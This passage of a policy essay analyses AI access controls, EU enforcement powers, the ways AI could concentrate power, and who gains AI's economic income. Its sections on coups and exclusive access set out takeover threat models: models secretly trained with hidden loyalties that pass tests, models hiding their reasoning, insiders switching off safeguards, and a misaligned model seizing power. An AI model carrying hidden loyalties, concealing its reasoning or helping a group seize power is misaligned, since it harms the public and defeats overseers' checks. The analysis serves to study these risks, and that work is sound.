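People outside the US have the least protection. The June letter applied equally to a nurse in Canada and a Russian intelligence officer, and neither could vote against the officials responsible. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes access as moving quietly out of "open politics" and into national security. An allied government can lobby Washington on behalf of its hospitals and banks, but those institutions could still lose a model overnight for reasons the US never gives them.

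### The European Union's powers

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU, and fine the provider up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). Under the Act, developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, but they must notify the Commission when a model crosses the computing threshold for systemic risk.

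On paper, this system is fairer than the American one. The European Parliament and national governments passed the Act, and anyone can read it. The Commission has to give reasons for restricting a model and normally has to hear the company first. The company can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts. The rules for models with systemic risk apply to both open-weight and closed models. But the Commission has had these powers for only four months, and how it uses them will be better evidence of fairness than the text of the Act.

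Most of these protections are for developers. A Spanish security researcher whom Anthropic turns down for Mythos can't use the Act to demand access or an explanation. The Act also doesn't require an American company to offer its best model in Europe. PPC Land reports that the day before Trump signed his order, the Commission confirmed it had reached an agreement with Anthropic for its own access to Mythos. The EU can keep a model off its market, but the Act gives the Commission no power to restore access if the US cuts Europeans off.

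## How unequal access could become unequal power

Concentration of power is a shift of economic, political or military control to a group that others can no longer check. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which almost all global power ends up with one country, one company or even one person. Less extreme examples include a president who can ignore the courts and a company that regulators can't punish because they depend on it too much.

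Wealth inequality is different from concentrated political power. A country can have enormous fortunes and still tax them if most voters want to. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries about inequality itself, but separately about a small group becoming so rich that it effectively controls government policy, while ordinary citizens have no influence because the economy no longer needs them. He notes that John D. Rockefeller's fortune reached about 2 percent of US GDP. The same share today would be $600 billion, and Elon Musk had roughly $700 billion in January 2026. Showing that such wealth had also concentrated power would require evidence that officials could no longer act against its owner.

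A company that sells most of the world's AI can overcharge its customers, but its power is still limited if a court can fine it or break it up. A general who overthrows a government gains power but may own little and sell nothing. Wealth and market share matter here because people can use them to gain power, for example by lobbying or by selling a government something it can't do without.

AI could concentrate power by helping a small group seize it, by making most people's work unnecessary to governments and companies, or by gradually taking over the roles through which people influence society.

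### A small group seizes power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the best-known case for the danger of deliberate seizure in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). They argue that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. Their argument has four premises:

1. Anyone who wanted to seize or keep power has needed many people's cooperation, and those people could refuse.
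2. AI will be able to do those people's work.
3. A small group could control such AI while nobody else has anything to match it.
4. Some group in that position would try to take power, and existing institutions would fail to stop it.

Historically, even dictators have needed the cooperation of soldiers, police and clerks, and Amodei notes that there are often limits to how inhumane these people are willing to be.

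It is less clear that AI could replace the people whose cooperation a coup needs. No country has a robot army that could hold its capital, and someone who shuts down the electricity grid still has to get people to obey. But AI might help a coup succeed without replacing everyone. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) draws on research that treats coups as coordination problems, in which military units are more likely to comply with whichever side seems to be in control. Plotters who used AI to take over communications could make themselves look like the winners, so they would need fewer supporters, though still some. A coup by a handful of people would probably require armed forces that are already largely automated. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists several ways to capture such forces, including cyberattacks and instructions that insiders have hidden in the software.

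One of the three risk factors that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify is AI that is loyal to particular people. A president could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that follow the president's orders, legal or not. It would help if a legislature required military AI to refuse illegal orders, but the people who buy and configure the systems usually work for the president, so someone else would have to check that they had obeyed the law.

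Another risk is that the people who train a model could secretly make it loyal to them, so that it passes every test and then acts on their behalf once an army or ministry relies on it. Developers test models extensively, and many employees would have a chance to notice. But tests can miss things, in part because advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning, according to sources who spoke to Mills. This makes hidden loyalty harder to rule out, though it doesn't show that anyone can plant one that works reliably.

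### Exclusive access to powerful capabilities

The remaining risk factor, exclusive access, is the one most closely connected to how companies release their models. If only a few people can use AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people or hacking, they could use it to build up money, secrets and influence long before they openly challenged a government. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* imagines a case in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next model, and some of them gradually start using it for their own ends.

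The obvious objection is that no developer is nearly far enough ahead to overpower a state. Anthropic's staff have had models about two months before the public, and rival companies are close behind. If capability doubles every four months, a two-month lead makes a model only about 1.4 times as capable.

The lead could grow, however, if a company uses its best model to build the next one. Suppose a developer starts two months ahead and then improves twice as fast as its rivals for six months. It would finish eight months ahead, measured at the rivals' pace, and its advantage would grow from

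2^(2/4) ≈ 1.4 times

to

2^(8/4) = 4 times.

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 makes this scenario more plausible but doesn't show that it is happening. METR compared Anthropic's progress with the company's own earlier progress, and other developers are also using AI to speed up their research.

Comparing models' test scores also leaves out two advantages that insiders keep after a public release. Insiders may be able to turn off the safeguards and get answers to hacking requests that the public version refuses. They can also run far more copies, enough to search for weaknesses in a thousand networks at once. Amodei suggests that companies publicly promise not to let individuals use large amounts of computing "in unaccountable ways".

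A brief lead in AI might be enough for some purposes, such as stealing secrets. GPT-6.2 Astra usually needed less than a day to break into a simulated company network, and an intruder in a real one can steal files or leave a way back in before anyone else has a comparable model. Governing a country is much harder than stealing secrets, and to keep power, the group would have to turn its temporary lead into something lasting, such as control of weapons or of the officials who could stop it.

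Another objection is that a conspiracy inside an AI company would be hard to hide, because thousands of employees use the internal models and might notice an executive diverting computing power to a secret project. This is a real obstacle today, but it would be a smaller one if AI replaced the employees who run the computers and read the records. The attack on Hugging Face also suggests that companies can miss what happens on their own systems, since OpenAI traced it to one of its own models only afterwards.

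Governments are a further obstacle to a takeover by an AI company. In June 2026, the Commerce Department got Anthropic to switch off its two best models with a single letter. This is strong evidence that the US government can still overrule an AI company, so a takeover by a company alone looks unlikely for now. But the concern then becomes the government's own power. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* notes that elected leaders who gradually expand their own powers now cause more democratic decline than classic coups do. Such leaders already command the police and the army, so if they could also decide who gets the best AI, and get it first themselves, they would face far fewer obstacles than a company executive would.

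It is hard to know whether anyone would attempt an AI-enabled coup. A comment on the forum version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would have to trust AI to carry out the coup and couldn't easily have people control the AI at the same time, so a misaligned model might take power for itself. This danger should deter careful people, but people who attempt coups often accept terrible risks.

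At the end of 2026, exclusive access gives insiders advantages, but not enough to take over a country. That would change if one developer's lead began to grow quickly, or if a government automated its army before deciding who could check its orders.

### Amodei on the power of AI companies

In January, Amodei ranked the groups he feared might use AI to seize or abuse power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He admitted that it was "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to include them. These companies control large data centres, understand the models best, and in some cases are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. He wrote that they could, for example, "brainwash their massive consumer user base".

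He ranked companies last because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. Much of what they would need to do to build an AI-powered autocracy would be illegal or extremely suspicious. These are good reasons to worry more about governments using armies and mass surveillance. They are less reassuring about persuasion or lobbying, which don't require soldiers or police.

The law also restrains a company only if officials are willing to enforce it. Amodei thinks money is already weakening that willingness. AI data centres account for a substantial part of US economic growth, which ties the government's political interests to the companies' financial ones. He sees the effects in technology companies' reluctance to criticise the government and in the government's opposition to regulating AI. He also doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which exists mainly to protect shareholders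 and prevent fraud, is adequate for AI companies.

By June, Amodei was treating companies and governments more evenly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he worried that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He compared AI companies to the East India Company, the British trading firm that came to rule much of India, and to the industrial giants of America's Gilded Age. He also wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Axios covered the essay on 10 June in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Two days later, the government took Anthropic's models away under export rules that offered little such protection.

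Quartz interpreted Amodei's January essay partly as a positioning statement, with a billionaire who is helping to lead a race asking society to restrain it. His interests are a reason to examine his remedies, though they don't make his warning wrong. Blocking chip sales to China, which he calls perhaps the most important single action, would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. He offers Anthropic's own Long-Term Benefit Trust as a model for restraining companies, but the trust's members choose their own successors, so the public has no say in it.

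### When governments and companies stop needing people's work

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that most people could lose power without a coup. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Governments and companies invest in ordinary people mainly because they need their work, their taxes or their support.
2. AI will do most work better and more cheaply than people.
3. Governments and companies will then get their income from AI instead.
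4. They will therefore stop investing in people, who will have too little bargaining power to make them continue.

Governments build schools partly because educated people earn more and pay more tax, and companies offer good salaries because skilled workers can leave. Workers can't effectively threaten to strike if AI can replace them. Drago and Laine expect large companies to stop hiring junior staff first, then cut jobs at successively higher levels. They say their most speculative prediction is that some companies might eventually have no human employees.

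People might still want human teachers or nurses, however good AI became. Drago and Laine accept that parents may well prefer a human teacher, but argue that a government that no longer gains from educated workers has no economic reason to fund the school. Governments also fund schools because voters insist on it, so this argument holds only if voters have lost their influence too.

Another objection is that companies need customers, and people without wages can't buy anything. Drago and Laine answer that the owners of AI would still have their own goals, such as security, territory or settling Mars, and could trade land, energy and computing power with one another. This is possible, but it would be a huge change. Consumers account for around 70 percent of spending in the US economy, so most of today's large companies would lose their main source of income during the transition. These companies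 would have a strong reason to support policies that kept people spending.

#### Testing the comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine's main evidence comes from countries that depend on natural resources. A government that gets its money from oil depends less on its people's work, and many such governments neglect their people, a pattern political scientists call the resource curse. The Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth over $24 trillion, but an estimated 73.5 percent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine also discuss countries that avoided the worst effects of the resource curse.

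| Country | Income from oil and other resources | What happened | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | About 30% of government revenue | The country saved over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person | It was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service |
| Oman | Slightly over $8,000 per person, 1995–2014 | Deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, 1971–2010 | Its rulers feared revolt and bought support with public services |
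| Equatorial Guinea | About the same as Oman | Deaths fell only from 263 to 109 | The president's small circle kept the money |

Oman and Equatorial Guinea were both poor in the 1970s, and a single autocrat then ruled each country for decades. Their people lived very different lives despite similar incomes, so resource wealth alone does not determine how a government treats its citizens.

Drago and Laine accept this but doubt that Oman's solution would work with AI. An autocratic government with AI surveillance and armed drones might no longer fear revolt, and rulers who give people benefits out of fear can take them back when the fear passes.

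Norway is a bigger problem for Drago and Laine's claim that governments generally abandon people whose work they no longer need for revenue. They cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries with fairly strong democracies avoided the damage. Many of the countries likely to earn the most from AI are established democracies. Drago and Laine respond that few countries are governed as well as Norway, and that freedom had declined worldwide for 19 years in a row. This is a reason to worry about some democracies, but it doesn't show that governments generally behave this way.

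But Norway has always needed its people. About 70 percent of the government's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still run the oil platforms, the army and the courts. Every oil state depends on people to some degree, because someone has to extract the oil and protect the government. If AI could do all of that, governments would be less dependent on their citizens than any oil state has been. Norway's example therefore shows that good institutions can withstand a partial loss of citizens' bargaining power, but not whether they could withstand a nearly complete one.

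Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If that share rose towards the share that oil states get from oil, while income taxes shrank, their prediction would look much stronger.

### Losing influence without a villain

In both of the previous arguments, somebody ends up in charge. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of society even if nobody tried to take it from them. They give six claims, which come down to four steps:

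1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well, partly because they need people to work and take part.
2. Competition will push companies, governments and individuals to hand more and more of these roles to AI.
3. People will then have less influence, both through deliberate choices such as voting and through simply being needed.
4. A loss of influence in one area will weaken it in others, until people can no longer correct the course.

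Being needed gives people influence that doesn't depend on voting. For example, shops sell coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because someone values their work. If AI did the work and received most of the spending, the economy could grow quickly while producing less and less of what people want.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people live comfortably, perhaps on government payments, but have little influence over where society is going. In the absolute case, they struggle to afford necessities because AI businesses can pay more for land and energy.

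People might let this happen because each decision to hand something over to AI could be sensible on its own. A company whose managers review every purchase may lose to a competitor whose AI decides in seconds. A country that insists on human commanders may fear a faster enemy. In one simplified economic model that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages rise for a while and then collapse before AI has taken over every task, so people might see no reason to object until late. The argument is also hard to test, because rising wages would be consistent with it. Better evidence would be the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the amount of money it spends without supervision. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure both.

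Defenders of existing institutions would point out that governments regulate companies, voters can replace governments, and public opinion influences both. Kulveit and colleagues reply that these connections can also work against people, as when tobacco companies used their money for decades to influence laws and public attitudes. But many governments eventually restricted smoking despite the lobbying, so the example also supports the defenders' view. Still, correction can be slow, which matters more if AI is changing society quickly.

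The reply about redistribution is stronger. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it solves the economic problem by preserving people's purchasing power, but it makes the political problem worse because people come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them for taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the result could be bad for everyone even if every AI system followed its instructions. This challenges the further objection that people will stay in control because AI systems will do what their users want. For example, each company's AI might raise profits as instructed by replacing staff, until few people had wages to spend. This part of their argument is sound, because markets and elections have always been able to produce results that nobody intended.

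Why the owners of AI would also lose control is less clear. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to work too quickly, and on too large a scale, for people to supervise. But an owner who dislikes the results can still change the instructions, unless competition makes that ruinous or the AI resists. The early stages of gradual disempowerment would therefore probably look much like the intelligence curse, with power moving from workers to owners, while the owners' later loss of control is more speculative.

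### The case that AI is a normal technology

All three arguments assume that AI will spread through society faster than people can adapt. Narayanan disputes this in *AI as Normal Technology*, a project with his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor. He separates inventing new methods from developing useful products, their early adoption, and the longer period in which people adapt to them. He sees a big gap between an invention, such as a language model, and a product, such as an AI code editor, and warns that testing a model doesn't show whether the products built on it are useful.

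Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. If hospitals, armies and ministries are similarly slow to adopt AI, voters and courts will have many chances to correct mistakes. Workers will also keep their bargaining power for longer, and a would-be dictator will still need human soldiers.

Competition and falling prices also make it harder for a small group to keep the best AI to itself. Several American companies build frontier models, Chinese developers publish models that are only months behind, and Anthropic's best models have become much cheaper since April.

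Events in 2026 partly support this view. Project Glasswing closely fits the pattern of rapid invention and slow adoption, because Mythos Preview found flaws in open-source software far faster than volunteers could patch them. Criminals also adapted slowly, and their AI-assisted attacks that autumn fell far short of what the best models could do in tests.

But AI companies adopted the technology extremely quickly, as shown by the jump in its use among OpenAI researchers. They didn't have to wait for a finished product or a long procurement process, and their staff were unusually good at using the models. If AI companies adapt in months while hospitals, courts and legislatures take years, that delay will widen the difference in power between them. So Narayanan's point is more reassuring about job losses than about exclusive access.

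Critics also question how much slow adoption can prove. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but argues that this doesn't make it a continuation of earlier technologies. A technology that could eventually do nearly all human work would be unusual even if it took 30 years to spread. Amodei agrees that some companies will take years to adopt AI, but says this will "merely buy us time", partly because new companies built around AI could replace the slow ones.

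With 20 years to adapt instead of three, a country could hold several elections, rewrite its tax laws and learn from mistakes made elsewhere. How much the normal-technology view weakens the case for concern therefore depends on whether governments use that time.

Competition among AI companies makes a takeover by one of them less likely, because rivals could expose or resist it. But competition also drives gradual disempowerment, because companies and countries hand over control to AI for fear of falling behind. And it does little for workers whose jobs AI can do, since they can be replaced cheaply whether one company sells the AI or several do. Lower prices would help these workers only if they still had an income.

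### If everyone had the same model

Drago and Laine describe research by McInnes and colleagues on how ancient weapons changed who held power. Bronze was scarce, so the small warrior elite who had bronze weapons dominated the battlefield. Iron later let societies arm large numbers of ordinary men, and power spread out. Giving everyone the same AI model might spread power in a similar way. It would reduce some of the dangers but do almost nothing about others.

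| Danger | If everyone had the same model |
|---|---|
| Exclusive access to powerful capabilities | Much smaller, though some people could still run more copies or turn off the safeguards |
| AI loyal to a leader | Almost unchanged, because the leader would still command the army and the civil service |
| AI with hidden loyalties | Possibly greater, because one compromised model would be everywhere |
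| Lost bargaining power | Mostly unchanged, because people's work would still lose value |
| Gradual disempowerment | Mostly unchanged, and perhaps faster |

Staged release and access tiers therefore most directly affect exclusive access. A shorter wait for the public would reduce insiders' advantage, while a permanent tier for selected users would preserve it. But equal access would give dangerous capabilities to criminals as well as to people trying to keep the powerful in check.

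Using a variety of models protects against hidden loyalties more than equal access does. If an army, a court and a newspaper all used the same model, whoever had secretly trained it to serve them could influence all three. If they used models from different developers, one model might detect a hidden loyalty in another.

A person who has lost a job to AI would gain something from access to the same model their former employer uses, such as free legal advice or help starting a business. But millions of others could start the same business, and the employer would still own the computers, buildings and land. To replace lost wages, people would need a share of the income from AI or part ownership of the things it needs to run.

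Equal access might even speed up gradual disempowerment, because everyone could delegate more decisions to AI. But equal access could also help people resist disempowerment, since citizens who understand a complicated law can object to it. In his June essay, Amodei proposed that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. This could protect people only if the government were unable to withdraw their model in the middle of the case.

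## Who receives the income from AI

The gains from AI can reach people as users, customers, workers, owners and taxpayers. Someone who gets free legal advice from a chatbot gains directly. A company that uses AI to cut its costs may lower its prices, but it can keep the savings if it has no competitors. Workers gain if AI helps them produce more and their employers raise their pay, and shareholders get the profits. Governments tax wages and profits, and can spend the money on people who didn't gain in the other ways.

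The same person can gain from AI in one way and lose in another. If an insurer replaces its claims staff with AI, a claims worker may save $50 a year on insurance but lose a $40,000 salary.

People can also benefit from AI without using it themselves. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes an aid team in Burkina Faso that had Claude turn clinic registers into digital dashboards. The dashboards revealed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases and showed that only 1,762 women had a health worker with them when they gave birth, although over 6,000 had received prenatal care. These figures don't measure how many patients recovered.

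### How much innovators have usually kept

The best historical reason for optimism is the economist William Nordhaus's 2004 estimate that American innovators had kept only about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations since the Second World War. Almost all the rest went to other people, mainly through lower prices.

When a company finds a cheaper way to make something, it can leave its price alone and keep the saving as extra profit, or competition can force the price down. To see how much innovators kept, Nordhaus compared productivity growth in US businesses outside farming with profits above the normal return on investment. These extra profits were too small for innovators to have kept much of the savings. He estimated that innovators captured about 7 percent of an innovation's value at first, and that this share shrank by about 20 percent a year as others copied them.

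A simplified formula shows how those two numbers produce such a small total. If people value later gains less, at a discount rate of r a year, the innovator's share of all present and future gains is:

0.07 × r/(r + 0.20)

With a discount rate of 9 percent, this comes to 2.2 percent. Investors have sometimes expected far more. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary of Nordhaus's paper, notes that internet-era companies gained about $6 trillion in market value between 1995 and 2000. That increase would have made sense if the companies could keep around 90 percent of the gains from much faster productivity growth.

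AI developers might keep less than past innovators, because open-weight models catch up within months. If the 7 percent share shrank at a rate of 100 percent a year, developers would keep 0.6 percent under the formula. But they might keep more, because few companies can afford to build a frontier model. If those companies captured half the value at first and their share shrank at a rate of 5 percent a year, they would keep 32 percent.

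Even if developers keep very little of AI's value, workers may not get the rest. Nordhaus left out the normal return on investment, so his 2.2 percent excludes the ordinary income of owners of data centres, land or power stations. If production needs more of these assets and fewer workers, their owners could receive much more of the economy's income, even if the inventors of AI received almost none. A translator who loses her job to AI may get free translations, but they don't replace her wages. So although Nordhaus's estimate is good evidence that developers will struggle to keep most of AI's value, it is weak evidence about who will receive the rest.

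Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* models how AI could affect the US economy by 2030. It treats each job as a bundle of tasks that AI may assist, automate or leave unchanged, and it allows for new tasks. In scenarios where economic growth is at most about twice its normal rate, unemployment stays within its historical range and wages hold steady or rise, depending on the industry. In scenarios where growth is faster than any in history, knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer, although society as a whole is far richer. These results depend on assumptions about how many tasks AI can take over, which is the main point in dispute.

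### A larger total and a smaller share

Labour's share is the part of an economy's income that workers receive as pay and benefits. The rest, including profits, rent and interest, goes to the owners of capital. If AI raised output by 10 percent while labour's share fell from 50 to 46 percent, workers' total income would rise by about 1 percent and capital owners' by about 19 percent.

| | Before | After | Change |
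|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 110 | +10% |
| Labour income | 50 | 50.6 | +1.2% |
| Capital income | 50 | 59.4 | +18.8% |

Workers and owners both gain on average, but owners get 94 percent of the extra income. Workers as a group would lose money only if their share of total income fell below 50/110, or about 45.5 percent.

Some workers could still lose badly. If 100 people earned equal shares of the original 50 and five lost their jobs, the other 95 would divide the 50.6 and each earn 6.5 percent more than before, while the five would earn nothing.

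Most families would also see little of the 18.8 percent, because the richest tenth of US households own nearly nine-tenths of company shares. Taxes would redistribute some of it. If the government taxed labour income at 30 percent and capital income at 20 percent, its revenue would rise by 8.2 percent. That is less than the growth in output, because a larger share of income would be taxed at the lower capital rate.

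### Labour's share of US income in 2026

American workers' share of income fell to a record low of 49.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Their share is pay and benefits as a percentage of gross domestic income, the total that people and companies earn from production in the country. 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

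The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* uses a different measure, which leaves out farms and government and adds an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own work. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, shows that labour's share on that measure peaked at 66.2 percent at the end of 1960.

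AI can account for only a small part of the fall in labor's share of US income. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Federal Reserve official Barr, in a November speech, dated the start of the decline to 2001, two decades before ChatGPT. By Phillips's figures, the share has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010. Even if AI caused the whole drop from that range to 52.8 percent, it would explain about 1 to 4 points of a 13.4-point fall.

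Economists disagree about the rest. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) lists weaker bargaining power, automation and changes in how business income is recorded. Changes in recording can lower labour's share without making anyone poorer. For example, if a doctor who owns a practice takes her earnings as profit instead of salary, recorded employee pay falls although her work and income stay the same. The AI boom could also lower labour's share without replacing any workers, because chipmakers' profits can grow faster than wages.

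There is little sign yet that AI has made the whole economy much more productive. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, said in September that the surprisingly strong productivity gains so far predated AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). If Daco is right, workers were getting a smaller share of growth before AI had contributed much to it.

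Large gains on particular tasks can be hard to see in national figures. If AI doubles the speed of tasks that take up 5 percent of all working hours, it saves 2.5 percent of all working hours, which raises output per hour by about 2.6 percent. Spread over three years, that is less than 1 percent a year, and productivity growth often varies by that much anyway.

The gains are easier to see inside an AI company. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic's staff wrote more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts per person as AI agents spread. The researchers also followed individual employees and found that each person's output rose as they adopted new tools. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. But even non-technical employees would have needed half their week to read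 everything their agents produced, so human attention limited the gains. An ordinary company, with older software and less enthusiastic staff, will probably gain more slowly.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The strongest evidence that AI may already be costing some people wages concerns workers in their early twenties. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms, to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could do or speed up their tasks.

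ChatGPT came out in November 2022. From then until June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Dividing one by the other gives the main result:

0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81

Employment of young people in exposed jobs was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with other jobs. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15 percent. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employment in the whole sample grew by about 6 percent, and even the most exposed group of occupations grew by about 4 percent.

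Companies mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed. Employment fell mainly in jobs where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising in jobs where they mainly use it as an assistant. This is what one would expect if companies were giving junior work to AI.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors don't claim to show that AI is the cause. Exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap shrinks once they account for how much education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data. But it has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology companies and computer jobs. AI probably caused part of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

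The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, has found little disruption from AI across the whole economy. Its tracker uses a dissimilarity index, the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore an earlier mix of jobs. If two jobs each employed half of all workers and the split moved to 47 and 53 percent, the index would be 3 percent. The first results, from October 2025, showed the mix of jobs changing slightly faster than in the past, but the faster change had begun before companies widely adopted AI (Datamation, *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*). Early in 2026 the lab still saw "stability, not major disruption" (Fortune, 2026). An update on 14 October again found no clear link between AI and employment (EconoTimes, *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*, 2026).

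The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also found no widespread job losses, and a shortfall confined to one age group barely changes a national index. If young people in exposed jobs made up 3 percent of the workforce, a 19 percent shortfall among them would equal about 0.6 percent of all jobs.

A third study is harder to reconcile with the payroll data. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the government's monthly household survey to examine unemployment in the summer of 2026. The rate for recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this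 broader rate did not increase significantly either.

Part of the explanation may be that a graduate who works in a café because they can't find a programming job still counts as employed. Fairlie and Wu's measure would miss that person, while the payroll study would count one fewer young programmer. The household survey is also much smaller than ADP's records, so it could miss a modest change. But if companies had stopped hiring graduates for office work, some increase in unemployment should have shown up by now.

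*California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) tracks AI-related job losses through unemployment insurance claims. People generally need a work history to claim, so such a tracker can detect layoffs but not jobs that companies never offered to new graduates.

Anthropic's hiring is consistent with the payroll data. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior positions made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring as agents spread, and that hiring managers put more weight on judgment and autonomy. But this is one unusual company, and junior positions can shrink as a share of hiring without falling in number. In a survey of Claude users for Anthropic's June Economic Index, 10 percent thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, while over a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60 percent.

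### What users gain and what companies earn

National income counts what people pay for a product, so even a very useful chatbot adds almost nothing to it if the chatbot is free. Consumer surplus is the value that users get beyond what they pay. In 2025, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated it by asking Americans how much money they would want in return for giving up generative AI for a month. The average was about $98. With 82 million users, that comes to roughly $97 billion a year, about 14 times the $7 billion or so that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google together earned from such products in 2024.

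These numbers fit Nordhaus's finding that most of an innovation's value goes to people other than the innovator. They may be too high, because people usually demand more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. They also leave out losses, such as the income an illustrator loses when clients switch to an image generator. The $98 a month is an average, so people who depend on AI for their work may account for much of the total.

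AI developers have since begun to collect more revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew from about $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. But developers pay much of their revenue to suppliers, mostly for computing. That money becomes profit for chipmakers and cloud companies, and wages for the people who build and run data centres.

OpenAI and Anthropic were still losing money in mid-2026, so their investors have been paying for part of what users get. Investors will eventually want a return, and the companies could then raise prices or offer less for free. Competition has so far pushed prices down, and it would limit any increase as long as customers could switch to a similar model.

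Shareholders can gain long before a company makes a profit, because their shares rise in value when investors expect future profits. Anthropic's early investors and staff have benefited this way. Since November, anyone with a brokerage account has been able to buy the company's shares, but at a price that already reflects high expectations.

### Who uses AI

Microsoft put the share of working-age people worldwide who use AI at 18.8 percent for the second quarter of 2026, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%* (2026). Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) put it at 16.3 percent at the end of 2025.

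| Place | Share of working-age people using AI, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Singapore | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 40.6% |
| United States | 33.0% |
| Global North | 28.8% |
| Japan | 24.7% |
| World | 18.8% |
| Global South | 16.2% |

The United Arab Emirates has the highest rate of AI adoption, at more than 70 percent, and *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (Jassem, 2026) reports that its lead over Singapore is growing. The adoption gap between the Global North and South is also widening, but most users live in the South. For adoption across the two regions to average 18.8 percent, the South must have about 79 percent of the world's working-age people, and therefore about 68 percent of the users.

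Microsoft estimates AI use by scaling up anonymised data from its own platforms to each country's population, rather than by surveying people, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). Coverage is poor in Russia, Iran and parts of China. The American figure is well below survey results. Pew found that about half of US adults used chatbots by February, and surveys of US workers give a similar share. Microsoft may miss people who use AI mainly on their phones, or survey respondents may report using a chatbot they tried only once or twice.

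Anthropic found a similar connection with income for Claude. Countries with 1 percent higher income per person tended to have 0.7 percent higher use relative to their working-age population. If that holds across the whole range, a country ten times as rich uses Claude about five times as much per working-age person (10^0.7 ≈ 5). This is a correlation for one company's product, and richer countries also have better internet connections and more office jobs. Within the US, use was evening out across states, and Anthropic (2026) estimated in January that they could reach equal use per person in two to five years if the trend continued.

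Students' coursework makes up the largest share of Claude use in the lowest-income countries, while personal use is most common in rich ones. A student who learns more because of AI may earn more later, but that gain will take years to show up in income statistics.

The Groundwork survey of US workers found that office workers use AI far more than manual workers. Among office workers, programmers use it especially heavily. Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 regular Claude users for its June index. Thirty percent worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 percent of the US workforce, and another 23 percent were managers, compared with 7 percent. Only 12 percent were women. The respondents were Claude users who chose to take part, so they don't represent the public, or even all Claude users.

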